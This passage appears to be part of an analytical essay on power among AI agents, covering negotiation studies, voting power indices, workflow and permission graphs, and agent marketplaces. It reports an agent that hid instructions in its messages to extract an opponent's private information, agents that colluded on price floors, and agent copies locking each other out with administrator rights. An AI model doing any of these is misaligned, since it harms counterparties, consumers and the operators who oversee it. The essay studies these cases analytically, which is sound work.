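The results of a competition at MIT seem to contradict this. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) invited people to write prompts for negotiating agents and ran more than 180,000 negotiations between the agents. According to MIT Sloan, entrants came from over 40 countries, and the scenarios ranged from simple sales to contracts with several issues. Realtid reports in *AI ska förhandla din lön* that warm and empathetic agents consistently did better than cold and ruthless ones.

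The contest's design explains part of the conflict. Entrants competed by writing prompts, so most of the differences between agents had to come from the prompts. In Anthropic's markets, the models also differed, and the instructions came from a short chat or from two fairly similar templates. A contest also attracts more unusual prompts. Clubic reports that one of the most effective agents got opponents to reveal private information by hiding instructions in its messages. This is more an attack on the other agent's software than a style of bargaining, and it would fail against a model that ignored such instructions.

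The competition also can't show by itself that warmth caused the good results, since people who asked for warmth may have written better prompts in other ways. Running the same prompt with and without the warm phrases, otherwise unchanged, would test this.

Ruthless bargaining might fail because it loses deals. Suppose B closes 96% of its purchases and gets half the surplus from each. If bargaining harder raises its share to 60%, B gains only when it still closes more than 80% of its purchases. Ruthlessness does more harm when a contract covers several issues, because an agent that won't discuss what the other side needs may miss trades that would help both.

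Sometimes, though, an agent loses very little when an offer fails. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compared 216 people, several language models and purpose-built Bayesian agents, which revise their estimates by the rules of probability. The Bayesian agents won the most surplus, with aggressive proposals that the other players often rejected. The game had several rounds and several players, so an agent whose proposal was rejected probably lost a turn but had other chances to trade. Hard bargaining seems even less risky in *E-Commerce Bench*. Of 12,060 finished negotiations with honest suppliers, 73 ended without a deal. The buying agent rejected the deal in 72 of those, and the supplier walked away in one. Any ranking from such a test will favour hard bargainers, so B's operator should find out how often A would walk away before relying on one.

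### Leverage and knowledge of the other side

Theory predicts that an agent with a good fallback will use it as leverage. Language models seem to do this poorly. *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compared how people and four models negotiate, including in six scenarios where one side had more power. People adapted smoothly to the situation and the other party. The models opened at the extremes of the range in which a deal was possible and aimed for fixed points, regardless of how much leverage they had.

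Liang and Xu's agents did respond to a difference in patience, but only by two-fifths of the predicted amount. Their prompts stated the discount factors and the exact payoff formula, which a real buying agent wouldn't have. Perhaps models can use leverage when it is given as a number but often fail to spot it in a description. This fits a result from *E-Commerce Bench*, in which 16 of the 18 models tended to pay more when they bought an item again from the same honest supplier, even though they now knew a price the supplier had accepted.

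This affects how we measure power, since an agent may have leverage that never shows in its deals. If C improved its offer to B by 10, equal bargaining weights would give B 5 more from A. If B ignored the offer, it would gain nothing, and a researcher who relied on the formula would wrongly conclude that B's fallback was worthless. The researcher could check whether B had leverage by telling it to mention C's offer and seeing whether the price changes. Ignoring the offer also helps the weaker side, so A might get a better deal than its bargaining position warrants.

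Knowing the other side's limits also seems like an advantage. In Project Deal, one Opus agent looking for a bicycle began by announcing that it could spend up to $100, which a human buyer would usually keep quiet. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such knowledge using ten current models. They gave agents either a rough hint about the other side or its exact values, keeping the rest of the game the same. In the main comparisons, copies of one model played against each other.

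In their bargaining game, a buyer and a seller with private values between 20 and 100 exchange price offers. The rough hint says only whether a profitable deal exists. If one side gets a share s of the surplus, the outcome scores

score = 4 × s × (1 − s)

and a failed negotiation scores 0. An even split scores 1, a 60/40 split 0.96 and a 90/10 split 0.36, so the score falls sharply only when a deal is very lopsided. In games of up to six messages, exact values raised the average for OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol from 0.71 to 0.83. For xAI's Grok 4.7 they lowered it from 0.71 to 0.17, which is what 96/4 splits in every game would give.

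The advantage of making the last offer before a deadline may explain Grok's result. The sixth message can only accept or reject, so the agent that opened the game makes the last offer. If that agent knows the other side's exact values, it can name a price that leaves the other side almost nothing. Claude Opus 5.5 had the same information but divided the gains evenly. The averages don't show which role did better, so this explanation needs to be checked against the individual deals. If it is right, the value to B of knowing A's exact costs depends on whether B's model will use them and on who makes the last offer.

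Information can also hurt both sides. In another of the experiments, three buyers and three sellers each named one price at the same time, with no second chance. Opus 5.5 agents achieved about 95% of the possible gains when they knew only how the buyers and sellers ranked, but 64% when they knew everyone's exact values. With exact values, each agent had a better idea of how much it could demand, and many got nothing because they demanded too much. For example, suppose a seller with a cost of 40 knows that a buyer would pay 90, and the buyer knows the seller's cost. If the seller asks for 80 and the buyer bids 50, they don't trade, and they miss a combined gain of 50.

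Exact values can also help. In a third game, where two agents swapped goods, they raised the total gain for Claude Sonnet 5 from 72% to 86% of the maximum, probably because its agents had been missing good swaps. For GPT-6 Sol, which already achieved 98% with a ranking of the other side's preferences, the total fell to 91%. With exact values, several models made more counteroffers that raised their own gain but reduced the total. The extra detail can help an agent that struggles to find good deals, but lead a more capable one to ask for too much.

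All these experiments gave exact values to both sides. A company more often worries about a one-way leak, where A learns the most that B would pay while B knows nothing about A's costs. We can't infer from the results for shared information how much such a leak would be worth to A.

### Losing without noticing

After Project Deal, Anthropic asked participants to rate the fairness of individual deals. Deals made by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and those made by Haiku agents averaged 4.06. Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker agent did worse and didn't seem to notice, and that people who get worse deals in a real market might not notice either.

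The fairness ratings are weaker evidence for this than they look. The scale ran from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). If the parties are the buyer and the seller, Haiku users who sold too cheaply would give ratings near one end and those who overpaid would give ratings near the other, so the average could stay close to 4 even if both groups noticed their bad deals.

The participants' rankings are more useful. Each person ranked the four sets of purchases and sales their agents had made, without knowing which models had made them. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, and 17 of them preferred the Opus result. With so few people, the true share who would prefer Opus could be from about 40% to 80%. The result therefore shows that the difference wasn't obvious, but not that people couldn't notice it. The price disadvantage was also small,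 at roughly $14 a person over five or six deals, and what people received may have mattered more to them. For example, one employee's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned.

Still, these participants could compare the results of all four markets before ranking them, which ordinary customers won't be able to do. B's owner will see one purchase order for the desks at 435, with nothing to show that another model would have paid 425. The owner therefore has no reason to complain or change provider, so a bad supplier of agents doesn't face the usual pressure. A small loss on each deal could also add up over thousands of purchases without anyone deciding to accept it.

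Unequal access would make this worse. Vaccaro, quoted by Clubic, thinks these agents could help people who could never afford a negotiator, but warns that existing advantages will grow if well-off people get the best agents first. Poorer people could fall behind while correctly believing that their agent got them a better price than they would have got alone.

Clients of human brokers have a similar problem, and US law requires stockbrokers to seek the best available price whether or not their clients would notice a worse one. Realtid reports that Anthropic's researchers draw this comparison in their account of Project Swap and suggest that agents may need a comparable certificate, along with a test of whether the agent has understood its client. A stockbroker's price is easy to check when thousands of identical shares change hands every minute, but an order for forty desks has no such reference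 price. The closest substitute is to rerun the purchase with another model in B's place and a stand-in for A, though the result's reliability depends on how closely the stand-in matches A.

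## Pivotal power in votes and workflows

The bargaining examples assumed that the compliance agent K approves whatever B and A agree on. But K can refuse, which leaves no surplus to divide. K has this power because the rules require its approval for a purchase, so it doesn't need to negotiate well.

Political scientists study such rules as simple voting games, which consist of a list of players and a rule that marks every group of them as winning or losing. A winning group can bring about the result without anyone else. The group of all players wins, the empty group loses, and adding a player to a winning group never makes it lose. A player is pivotal for a losing group if adding that player makes the group win.

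More votes don't always mean more power. Napel (2017), in *Voting Power*, describes a three-member council that decides by simple majority, with the votes split 48%, 37% and 15%. Any two members can pass a proposal, so all three have equal power. Felsenthal and Machover (2003), in *A Priori Voting Power*, describe a member with no power at all in what is now the EU's Council of Ministers. From 1958 to 1972, France, Germany and Italy had 4 votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had 2 each, Luxembourg had 1, and a proposal needed 12. Luxembourg's vote could never change the result, because it would have mattered only if the others cast exactly 11 votes for a proposal, and their votes always added up to an even number.

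### Two ways of counting

For the Shapley–Shubik index, imagine that the players join one at a time in random order. In every order, exactly one player turns the growing group from losing to winning. Player i's index is the share of all orders in which that player is i:

SS_i = Σ [s! × (n − s − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every group S that doesn't contain i. There are n players, and s of them are in S. The first bracket is the share of player orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i. Since v is 1 for a winning group and 0 for a losing one, the second bracket is 1 if i is pivotal for S and 0 otherwise.

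The Banzhaf index counts groups and disregards order:

Bz_i = Σ [v(S with i) − v(S)] / 2^(n − 1)

Player i's Banzhaf index is the share of the 2^(n − 1) groups without i for which i is pivotal. It equals the probability that i's decision settles the result if every other player tosses a fair coin. Shapley–Shubik values always add up to 1, but Banzhaf values usually don't, so many researchers rescale Banzhaf values into shares. *Computing Power Indices in Weighted Majority Games with Formal Power Series* (2025) divides by 2^n instead of 2^(n − 1), which halves every value. Banzhaf figures from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

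In the office-equipment market, a deal needs B, K and at least one of A and C. A is pivotal only if B and K have joined before it and C hasn't, which happens in 2 of the 24 orders of these four agents. A and C therefore get 1/12 each, and B and K get 5/12 each. For the Banzhaf index, A is pivotal for only one of the eight groups that the other three agents can form, the group of B and K. B is pivotal for three: K with A, K with C, and K with both.

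| Agent | Shapley–Shubik | Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|
| B (buyer) | 5/12 | 3/8 |
| K (compliance) | 5/12 | 3/8 |
| A (supplier) | 1/12 | 1/8 |
| C (supplier) | 1/12 | 1/8 |
| M (marketplace) | 0 | 0 |

M gets zero, although it ranks the offers, because these figures cover only whether a deal happens and not which supplier gets it.

If C leaves the market, A becomes as necessary as B and K. Each then has a Shapley–Shubik index of 1/3 and a Banzhaf index of 1/4. A's power rises a lot on both measures, although A itself hasn't changed. B's power falls because it has fewer ways to make a deal.

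The Banzhaf index also separates power from luck. If everyone tosses a coin, the probability that a player ends up on the side that prevails is

1/2 + Bz_i / 2

B would get its way 69% of the time and M 50%. Subtracting 50%, the rate for a player with no power, and doubling the result gives the index. The psychiatrist Lionel Penrose used this relationship in 1946 to define the measure, which Banzhaf later reinvented.

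### Workflows as voting games

Most agents carry out steps in a workflow rather than vote, and a project fails if it has a step that none of them can do. Marino and colleagues apply the same indices to such workflows by drawing them as Petri nets. A Petri net has places, which hold tokens, and transitions, which represent steps. A token might represent a finished draft or an approved budget. A step can happen once every place that leads into it holds enough tokens. It then uses up those tokens and puts new ones in the places that follow.

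Marino and colleagues list the agents that can carry out each step. A group of agents wins if it has at least one member able to do each step in some sequence that leads from the start to the goal. With that rule, both power indices work as they do for votes.

They compare these indices with two measures that don't use groups. The usability index measures how much of the work an agent could do. For each step, an agent able to do it scores 1 divided by the number of agents able to do it, and any other agent scores 0. The index averages these scores over the possible runs. The published figures include partly finished runs, so early steps count for more. The gatekeeper index measures how many later steps depend on an agent. If every route to step Y passes through step X, and X is the last such step before Y, the agents able to do X share the credit for Y.

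Each test case has three agents, a1, a2 and a3. In the bottleneck, all three can do the first two of three steps, but only a1 can do the last. In the funnel, all three can do the first step, a1 and a2 can do the second, and only a1 can do the last. In the fork-join workflow, an opening step splits the work into two branches, and a closing step requires both. All three agents can do the opening and closing steps, a1 and a2 can do one branch, and only a3 can do the other. The table lists the scores in the order a1, a2, a3, with Banzhaf values as shares.

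| Workflow | Usability | Gatekeeper | Shapley–Shubik | Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck | 0.407, 0.296, 0.296 | 0.333 each | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Funnel | 0.454, 0.343, 0.204 | 0.417, 0.417, 0.167 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Fork-join | 0.299, 0.299, 0.403 | 0.333 each | 0.167, 0.167, 0.667 | 0.200, 0.200, 0.600 |

In the fork-join case, a3 is pivotal in the 4 of 6 orders (0.667) where it doesn't come first. It is pivotal for three groups, while a1 and a2 are pivotal for one each, so its Banzhaf share is 3/5, or 0.600. The gatekeeper index doesn't reflect a3's special role because it counts only the opening step, which every agent can do.

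The measures differ most on a1 in the bottleneck. Both power indices assign all the power to it, because a1 could do the whole job alone and the other agents can't finish without it. The gatekeeper index gives all three agents the same score, because no later step depends on the last step. This is a serious weakness for measuring the power to block. If K's approval is the last step of a purchase, the index gives K no credit for it.

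The power indices are the same for the funnel and the bottleneck, even though a3 can do two of the steps in the bottleneck and only one in the funnel. They are also zero for a2 in both cases, because the rule for winning doesn't limit how much one agent can do. If a1 had a queue of other jobs, a2 might determine whether this job finished on time.

Steps in a real workflow can also fail, so Marino and colleagues replace the 0 or 1 for each group with the probability that the group reaches the goal. They test this on a model of table football. In a 4-4-2 formation, each of the two attackers has a Shapley–Shubik index of 0.224 and each of the four defenders has 0.052. Usability ranks defenders higher, at 0.153 each compared with 0.056 for each attacker, because every attack starts in defence. These measures all require a goal that the workflow diagram can express. A purchase that goes through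 but delivers the wrong desks would count as a success unless the diagram includes a check for it.

### Winning groups in real coding agents

*AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) examines winning groups in 13 configurations of three coding tools that people already use: OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI, and OpenCode. For each of 599 outcomes, such as reading a credentials file, it looks for the smallest groups of participants that could bring it about. The participants are the main agent, the human user, any AI reviewer and any helper agents.

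When Codex asks for approval, the agent can bring about 318 outcomes alone and another 279 together with the user. In Full Access mode, it can bring about all 599 alone. Full Access therefore adds only two possible outcomes and mainly removes the user's veto over 279. In most modes of Gemini CLI, turning on an AI reviewer leaves the same 552 outcomes possible but makes the reviewer necessary for all except 11.

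Chen and colleagues score a participant as 1 divided by the size of the smallest group in which it is needed, averaged over the outcomes, rather than using either power index. If one agent can delete a file alone and an operator adds a second that can too, the first agent's Shapley–Shubik and Banzhaf indices both fall from 1 to 1/2, because it is no longer pivotal when the second is already in the group. Its score from Chen and colleagues stays at 1. That score seems better for a security team worried about what a single agent could do, because the first agent is as dangerous as before.

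Their score is less useful for identifying who can block a result. It gives B, K, A and C 1/3 each, because the smallest group that contains any of them has three members. These equal scores don't show that the company can replace A but not K. Chen and colleagues also point out that people accept most permission prompts, so a user who is pivotal under the rules may rarely stop anything in practice.

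### Deciding a result and winning a prize

The two indices come from different ideas of power. Felsenthal and Machover match the Banzhaf index with what they call I-power, a voter's influence over whether a proposal passes. They match the Shapley–Shubik index with P-power, the share of a fixed prize that a voter can expect when the winning side divides it. Their history of the field, *Voting power measurement* (2005), describes how researchers came to confuse the two kinds of power and treated influence as if it were money to share out.

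In a panel of three reviewing agents, each reviewer is pivotal for half of the groups that the other two can form under majority rule, and for a quarter of them under unanimity. The Shapley–Shubik index is 1/3 in both cases, and so is the Banzhaf index after rescaling to shares. An operator who wants to know whether unanimity weakens each reviewer's influence over the result therefore needs the Banzhaf figures before rescaling.

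K has I-power but should have no P-power. It is allowed to refuse a purchase but not to charge for its approval, so its Shapley–Shubik figure of 5/12 doesn't entitle it to any of the surplus of 100. The figures would make sense as shares only if all the agents could bargain over a common prize.

Even then, Napel recommends another measure, the nucleolus, for committees that divide a surplus. It is the division that leaves the most dissatisfied group as little dissatisfied as possible, then the next most dissatisfied group, and so on. For the office-equipment deal, this gives B and K half each and the suppliers nothing, since the company can replace either supplier with the other. A simple voting game has to treat A and C as equally good, but in the earlier bargaining example a deal with A was worth 100 and one with C only 30, which would give A some bargaining power.

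Felsenthal and Machover doubt that anyone can give P-power a consistent mathematical form, and suggest that researchers may have to abandon the Shapley–Shubik index. They cite Dennis Leech's study of companies with a few very large shareholders and many small ones. The Banzhaf index matched experts' judgements of the large shareholders' real power much better than the Shapley–Shubik index did.

Napel defends the Shapley–Shubik index as a measure of influence when players can change the proposal. If the most enthusiastic players join first, the pivotal player is the least enthusiastic one whose support the proposal needs, so the others have to make concessions to it. The Shapley–Shubik index therefore fits fairly well if B's operator rewrites an order until the last necessary agent agrees. The Banzhaf index fits better if K only approves or refuses a finished order.

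### Testing the assumptions

Both indices rest on assumptions about how often each group forms, and the difference between them comes down to whether the players' decisions go together. Suppose every agent agrees with the same probability p, and any value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely. B is pivotal if K agrees and at least one supplier does, which has probability

∫ p × [1 − (1 − p)²] dp = 2/3 − 1/4 = 5/12

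This is B's Shapley–Shubik index. If each agent's p is drawn independently, the result is the Banzhaf index, 3/8. The Shapley–Shubik index therefore suits agents whose willingness rises and falls together, perhaps because they all react to the quality of the same order. Neither index covers agents that always vote alike because they run on the same model.

Critics object that real voters don't toss coins. Felsenthal and Machover reply that the index is meant to measure only the power that a rule itself grants. Someone who designs a rule for years ahead can't know what each voter will want, and even a study of actual behaviour needs a baseline for comparison. This reply is convincing for a company deciding which agents should have a veto, but less so for an operator that already has a year of logs.

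That operator can replace the coin tosses with observed rates. Suppose B goes ahead with 90% of orders, K approves 95%, and each supplier makes an acceptable offer 90% of the time, all independently. K is then pivotal with probability 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.89, and A with probability 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.09. K's probability doesn't depend on its own approval rate, so an agent that has never refused anything can still be highly pivotal. If the agents' decisions aren't independent, the operator can instead count how often each combination of decisions occurs in the logs.

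However, if C seldom makes an acceptable offer because K's rules discourage it, C's low rate in the logs already reflects K's power. The calculation also holds the other agents' decisions fixed, but A might respond to a refusal by changing its offer and asking again, in which case K's refusal would only delay the deal.

The indices also leave out agenda-setting, because they take the proposal as given. The political scientists Geoffrey Garrett and George Tsebelis raised this objection to studies of the EU, where the European Commission drafts proposals and other bodies amend them before the Council votes. Felsenthal and Machover answer that a model can combine the rules of several bodies into one. Napel thinks standard indices still fail to capture strategy across several stages, but reports that they were a fairly good first approximation to the results of a more detailed model of EU law-making.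 The approximation may be worse for agents that can write any message at any time, since the EU's procedure has only a few fixed stages.

Exact calculation takes much more computing as agents are added, because each new agent doubles the number of groups. Twenty agents can form more than a million groups. Marino and colleagues measured this exponential growth from 6 to 20 players and concluded that the power indices are unsuitable for real workflows.

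That conclusion seems too pessimistic. If the rule uses voting weights, a program can count all the groups with the same total weight together. *Exact power indices for plurality-voting ensembles* (2026) uses symmetry in a similar way for groups of classifiers, which are programs that sort items into categories. On any test item, all the classifiers that answer correctly have the same index, as do all those that answer wrongly, so the program computes only two values.

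Sampling works for any rule. With 10,000 random orders, the estimate for B would usually be within about 0.01 of the true value, 5/12, however many other agents there were. But the researcher must be able to check quickly whether a given group wins. This is easy with a written rule, whereas a team of language models whose success depends on the quality of its answer must be run again for every check.

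### Credit for a team's output

Developers run such checks, mostly to decide which agent deserves credit for a team's result. They use the Shapley value, the same average over orders used earlier to divide the influence of two redundant warnings between A and M. It works like the Shapley–Shubik index, except that v can be any number, such as a test score or a profit.

*Shapley-Coop* (2025) uses the Shapley value to set payments between self-interested agents. *Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems* (2026) subtracts each agent's running cost and proposes estimating its credit in advance. A system could then use the estimates to decide which agents to call and what to pay them when they belong to different providers. *HiveMind* (2025) uses credit to decide how to improve agents' prompts, and saves computation by skipping groups of agents that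 could never produce an output.

Other developers use it in training. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) divides a team's score among its agents and gives negative credit to agents that make the result worse. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) includes Shapley-based credit in each agent's training reward and reports an average improvement of 14% over earlier multi-agent methods. The reward also had two other parts, so that figure doesn't isolate the benefit of the Shapley credit.

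Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, found that the exact calculation took about 96 model calls for each medical question, even with only three agents. The scores were also unstable. When a language model graded the same answers three times, its verdicts split two to one on 22% of the criteria for at least one group of agents. Their alternative method uses a single run to trace which agents' statements support the final answer. It needed about 14 calls, and its rankings of the agents had a correlation of 0.81 with the exact ones, compared with 0.58 for removing one agent at a time.

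The same study shows why credit isn't the same as power. In one workflow, several specialist agents worked in parallel and a final agent merged and formatted their answers. The formatter added almost no content, so it got very little credit. But when Jiang and colleagues deliberately corrupted it, the team's score fell sharply, because no agent came after it to correct what it wrote.

An agent's Shapley credit can be much smaller than its power. In an invented example, a writing agent's draft scores 80 and a formatter raises that to 82. The formatter adds 2 if it joins after the writer and nothing if it joins before, so its Shapley credit is 1 and the writer's is 81. But if a faulty formatter could cut the score to 10, the formatter's behaviour could change the result by 72 points. The Shapley value does not reflect this because it compares a working agent with an absent one. Measuring the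 formatter's power requires comparing its best possible output with its worst, as Pieroth and colleagues' impact measure does.

Credit can also exceed power. A may deserve most of the credit for the desks it delivers, but has little power over whether the company gets desks, because C could have supplied them. A company that supervised agents according to their credit would watch A closely and hardly check the formatter.

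## Power from position, permissions and control of the rules

A has little power over whether the company gets desks, because the company can turn to C instead. In 1962 the sociologist Richard Emerson built a general account of power on this idea. One party's power over another equals the other's dependence on it:

power of A over B = dependence of B on A

B's dependence on A rises with how much B wants what A controls, and falls as B finds other sources of it. B depends heavily on K, because it can't order desks without approval and only K can approve. Even if only one shop sold engraved nameplates for the desks, B would hardly depend on that shop, because the company can do without nameplates.

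We can measure dependence by what each party would lose if the other withdrew. In the earlier bargaining example, B could gain 30 by buying from C, and A has no other buyer. At a price of 410, B gets 90 of the surplus of 100, so it would lose 60 if A withdrew, while A would lose only 10 if B did. At 435, the Nash price with equal weights, each would lose 35. If C leaves the market, the Nash price moves in A's favour and each would lose 50. Because equal weights always lead to a price at which the losses match, a researcher who measures dependence only after the parties agree will find them equally dependent, even though their fallbacks affected the price.

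Emerson also described how a weaker party can reduce its disadvantage. B's company could keep its old desks for another year, invite a third supplier, become a more valuable customer to A, or join other buyers so that A can't play them off against each other.

### Dependence networks

In the 1990s Cristiano Castelfranchi, Jaime Sichman and Rosaria Conte defined dependence among software agents in a way that a program can compute. The program starts with each agent's goals, its plans for reaching them, the actions it can take and the resources it controls. It then finds the steps in each plan that the agent can't carry out alone. The agent depends on the others that can carry out those steps. If several agents can do the same step, it needs only one of them, but some plans need several agents at once.

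| Agent | Goal | What it lacks | Who can provide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | Get desks | Desks | A or C |
| B | Get desks | Approval | K |
| A | Sell desks | An order | B |
| A | Sell desks | Approval | K |
| C | Sell desks | An order | B |
| C | Sell desks | Approval | K |

A and B depend on each other for different goals, so each has something to trade. A and C don't depend on each other, but both depend on B. K's goal is that purchases follow the rules, and it can refuse a purchase that breaks them without help from A, B or C. So B can't win K's approval by offering something in return.

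Like a simple voting game, the network shows which alternatives exist but not how good they are. For example, it can show that B has two sources, but a researcher would have to add a value to each link to work out how much B would lose without A.

Each agent in this model also keeps its own description of the others, which may be incomplete. If M leaves C off the list and B doesn't know that C exists, B's network shows A as the only source of desks. B doesn't depend on A any more than before, but it will probably bargain as if it did. We could detect this by drawing the network twice, once from what the agents can do and once from what B's context contains.

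### Access to shared resources

An agent's permissions determine much of what it can offer or withhold. In *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, Parisel (2026) argues that a security team can't judge permissions one at a time, because an agent may gain reach through other agents it can influence. Parisel maps these possibilities inside a company with an influence graph, which has an arrow from agent U to agent V if the pair meets two conditions.

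The first condition is a channel from U to V. Either U can write to something V can read, such as a shared file or a request queue, or the two can message each other directly. Parisel treats direct channels as two-way because an agent that only receives tasks still sends back results, which could steer the agent that assigned the tasks.

The second condition is that the pair's permissions reach across enough of the company. Parisel arranges the company's resources in a tree, with divisions near the top and single files or queues at the bottom, and defines

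distance between two resources = m / 2^(2D + 1)

where D is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both resources, and m runs from 1 to 2 depending on how sensitive they are. For a shared resource, the graph uses the largest distance between anything U can write and anything V can read. For a direct channel, it uses all the permissions of both agents. The arrow appears if this distance reaches a threshold that the security team chooses.

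An agent's effective autonomy is everything it may do, plus everything the agents along the arrows may do. In Parisel's worked example, a finance agent can write to wire-transfer records and to an authorisation queue. An engineering agent can read that queue and a release manifest. The wire-transfer records and the manifest are 1.75/8 = 0.219 apart, which just reaches the threshold. The widest distance is 0.055 within the finance agent's own permissions and 0.219, four times as much, within its effective autonomy.

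The graph is most useful for ruling influence out. If the threshold is zero, the list of permissions and channels is complete, and there is no path from U to V, then U has no listed way to affect V. The list has to include shared resources. Anthropic had groups of three to eight agents set prices for the same product. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on price floors by the third round. With no direct channel, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public listings board, a connection that a map of messages alone would not have shown.

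An arrow between two agents is weaker evidence. In the office-equipment market, A writes offers that M reads, M writes a list that B reads, and B writes orders that K reads. If every link passes the threshold, A's effective autonomy includes K's permission to approve orders, even though A can't approve anything itself. Parisel intends this as a worst case for security reviews and doesn't claim that one agent can command the other or that anything has passed between them. To find out whether A affects K's decisions, a researcher still has to change A's offer and replay the rest.

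The threshold can also remove an important relationship. Elsewhere in Parisel's example, one agent can approve or deny a release that another has requested. The decision queue and the release belong to the same small unit, so the distance is only 0.014 and no arrow runs from the deciding agent to the requesting agent. Parisel records this veto in a separate list of which approvals unlock which resources.

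The graph has further problems in a multi-party deployment. If each company forms its own branch at the top of the tree, resources in different companies are always at least 0.5 apart. With the threshold from the example, almost any channel between companies would then produce arrows, so the threshold would no longer separate important links from minor ones. B's owner would also need to know the permissions of A and M, whose owners have little reason to share them.

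### Agents that can remove each other's access

Permissions are fixed in the influence graph, but agents with administrator rights can change them during a task. Agents did this in Anthropic's experiment, where three agents were each told to rewrite the same program in a different language. The agents were copies of the same model and didn't know about each other at first. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes for each model it tested.

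Some episodes ended by force, when one agent locked the others out. Others ended when all but one agent gave up or all three agreed to a truce. Most episodes with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, while 98% of those with Mythos 5 ended in a truce.

At the start, each agent depended equally on the other two, since either could shut it out, so a score based on permissions would have been the same for all three. Once one agent removed the others' access, it no longer depended on them, but they needed it or a human to let them back in. That agent gained the decisive advantage by acting first, which no score based on the starting permissions could have predicted.

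The 98% figure also includes some Mythos 5 runs in which one agent locked the others out and later restored their access, which Anthropic counted as truces. That makes sense for studying how conflicts end, but for studying power it would be better to record who could exclude whom at each moment, because the agent that restored access still held power over the others while they were locked out. Comparing these runs with a baseline in which the agents could edit the program but not each other's accounts would also show how much of the conflict's outcome depended on administrator rights.

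### What passes through a marketplace

M can't lock anyone out of B's purchase, but most of what B knows about the market comes through M. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) simulated markets in which agents for up to 100 customers looked for a restaurant or a contractor among up to 300 businesses, each with its own agent. The customers' agents searched, asked questions, received offers and paid for one. A customer benefited only if the purchase included everything on their list, and the benefit was its value minus its price.

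Bansal and colleagues compared a keyword search that returned pages of ten businesses with a search that gave the agent the three best matches. Agents running on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the greatest possible benefit for customers when they were given the best matches, but did worse with the keyword search. Since the customers, businesses and models stayed the same, the difference in benefit measures how much power the search tool's operator had over what customers got.

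When the first search returned 100 businesses instead of three, the customers' total benefit fell by 4% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses regardless of how many they saw. M could therefore hurt B without hiding any offers, by making the good ones hard to find in a long list.

The timing of offers had an even larger effect. All the models strongly favoured the first offer they received, and Bansal and colleagues estimate that this made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as advantageous as a better offer. A business's place in the search results mattered less. Someone who studied only M's ranking could therefore miss a larger source of its power. If M forwards B's request to A a few seconds before forwarding it to C, A's offer will probably arrive first, even if M lists C at the top.

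Bansal and colleagues tested models from 2025, and newer ones may wait and compare offers. B's operator can check whether B does this by replaying the same offers in a different order. If the order changes B's choice, B could wait for a fixed time and then consider all the offers together. This would remove A's advantage from speed and with it M's power over timing.

### Centrality scores for M and K

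Researchers often score an agent's position using a map of who communicates with whom. Betweenness centrality counts the pairs of other agents whose shortest connection runs through a given agent. If a pair has two equally short connections and only one runs through the agent, the pair counts as half. Eigenvector centrality gives an agent a high score if its neighbours have high scores.

The office-equipment market is a hard test for both because everyone can bypass its hub, M, while K has a veto despite being at the edge. On the first map in the table, the suppliers reach B only through M, and only B communicates with K. The second map adds direct links between B and each supplier, usable if M goes offline. Eigenvector scores are scaled so that the highest is 1, and the last column repeats the Banzhaf index for whether a deal happens.

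| Agent | Betweenness, usual links | Betweenness, all possible links | Eigenvector, usual links | Eigenvector, all possible links | Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 3.5 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 3/8 |
| A or C | 0 | 0 | 0.54 | 0.71 | 1/8 |
| K | 0 | 0 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 3/8 |

K has the lowest score in every centrality column, although no purchase can go ahead without its approval. The map misses K's power because that power comes from a rule, and the map shows only links. Adding more links can't fix this, because an agent with a single link may have a veto or may only receive copies of the receipts.

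M has the highest betweenness score if we count only the usual links, but a very low one if we add the bypass. The high score exaggerates M's power to block, since M can't prevent a deal. But how it ranks the suppliers can decide which one wins, so the low score understates its influence. M's eigenvector centrality barely changes when we add the bypass and is near the top in both cases.

Rerunning a purchase with K refusing, with M offline or with M's list reversed is more informative than a centrality score, but takes more work. In a network of hundreds of agents, centrality scores could still help the operator choose where to start. The operator should then also test every agent whose approval the rules require, however few connections it has.

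### Who may enter the market

M's owner can also decide which agents may use the marketplace. Amazon and Perplexity, an AI company, have been in court over this since November 2025. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, includes an assistant that can shop on Amazon through a customer's account. Amazon told Perplexity to keep the assistant off its site, then sued under anti-hacking laws and won a temporary ban in March 2026.

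The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the ban on Perplexity's shopping assistant in August. According to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*, this was the first federal appeals ruling on whether agents acting for users may access online platforms. Judge Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, reasoned that the customer accesses Amazon's computers and uses the assistant as a tool, so Perplexity probably hadn't broken the hacking laws. The narrow opinion leaves open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways, and a footnote adds that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users.

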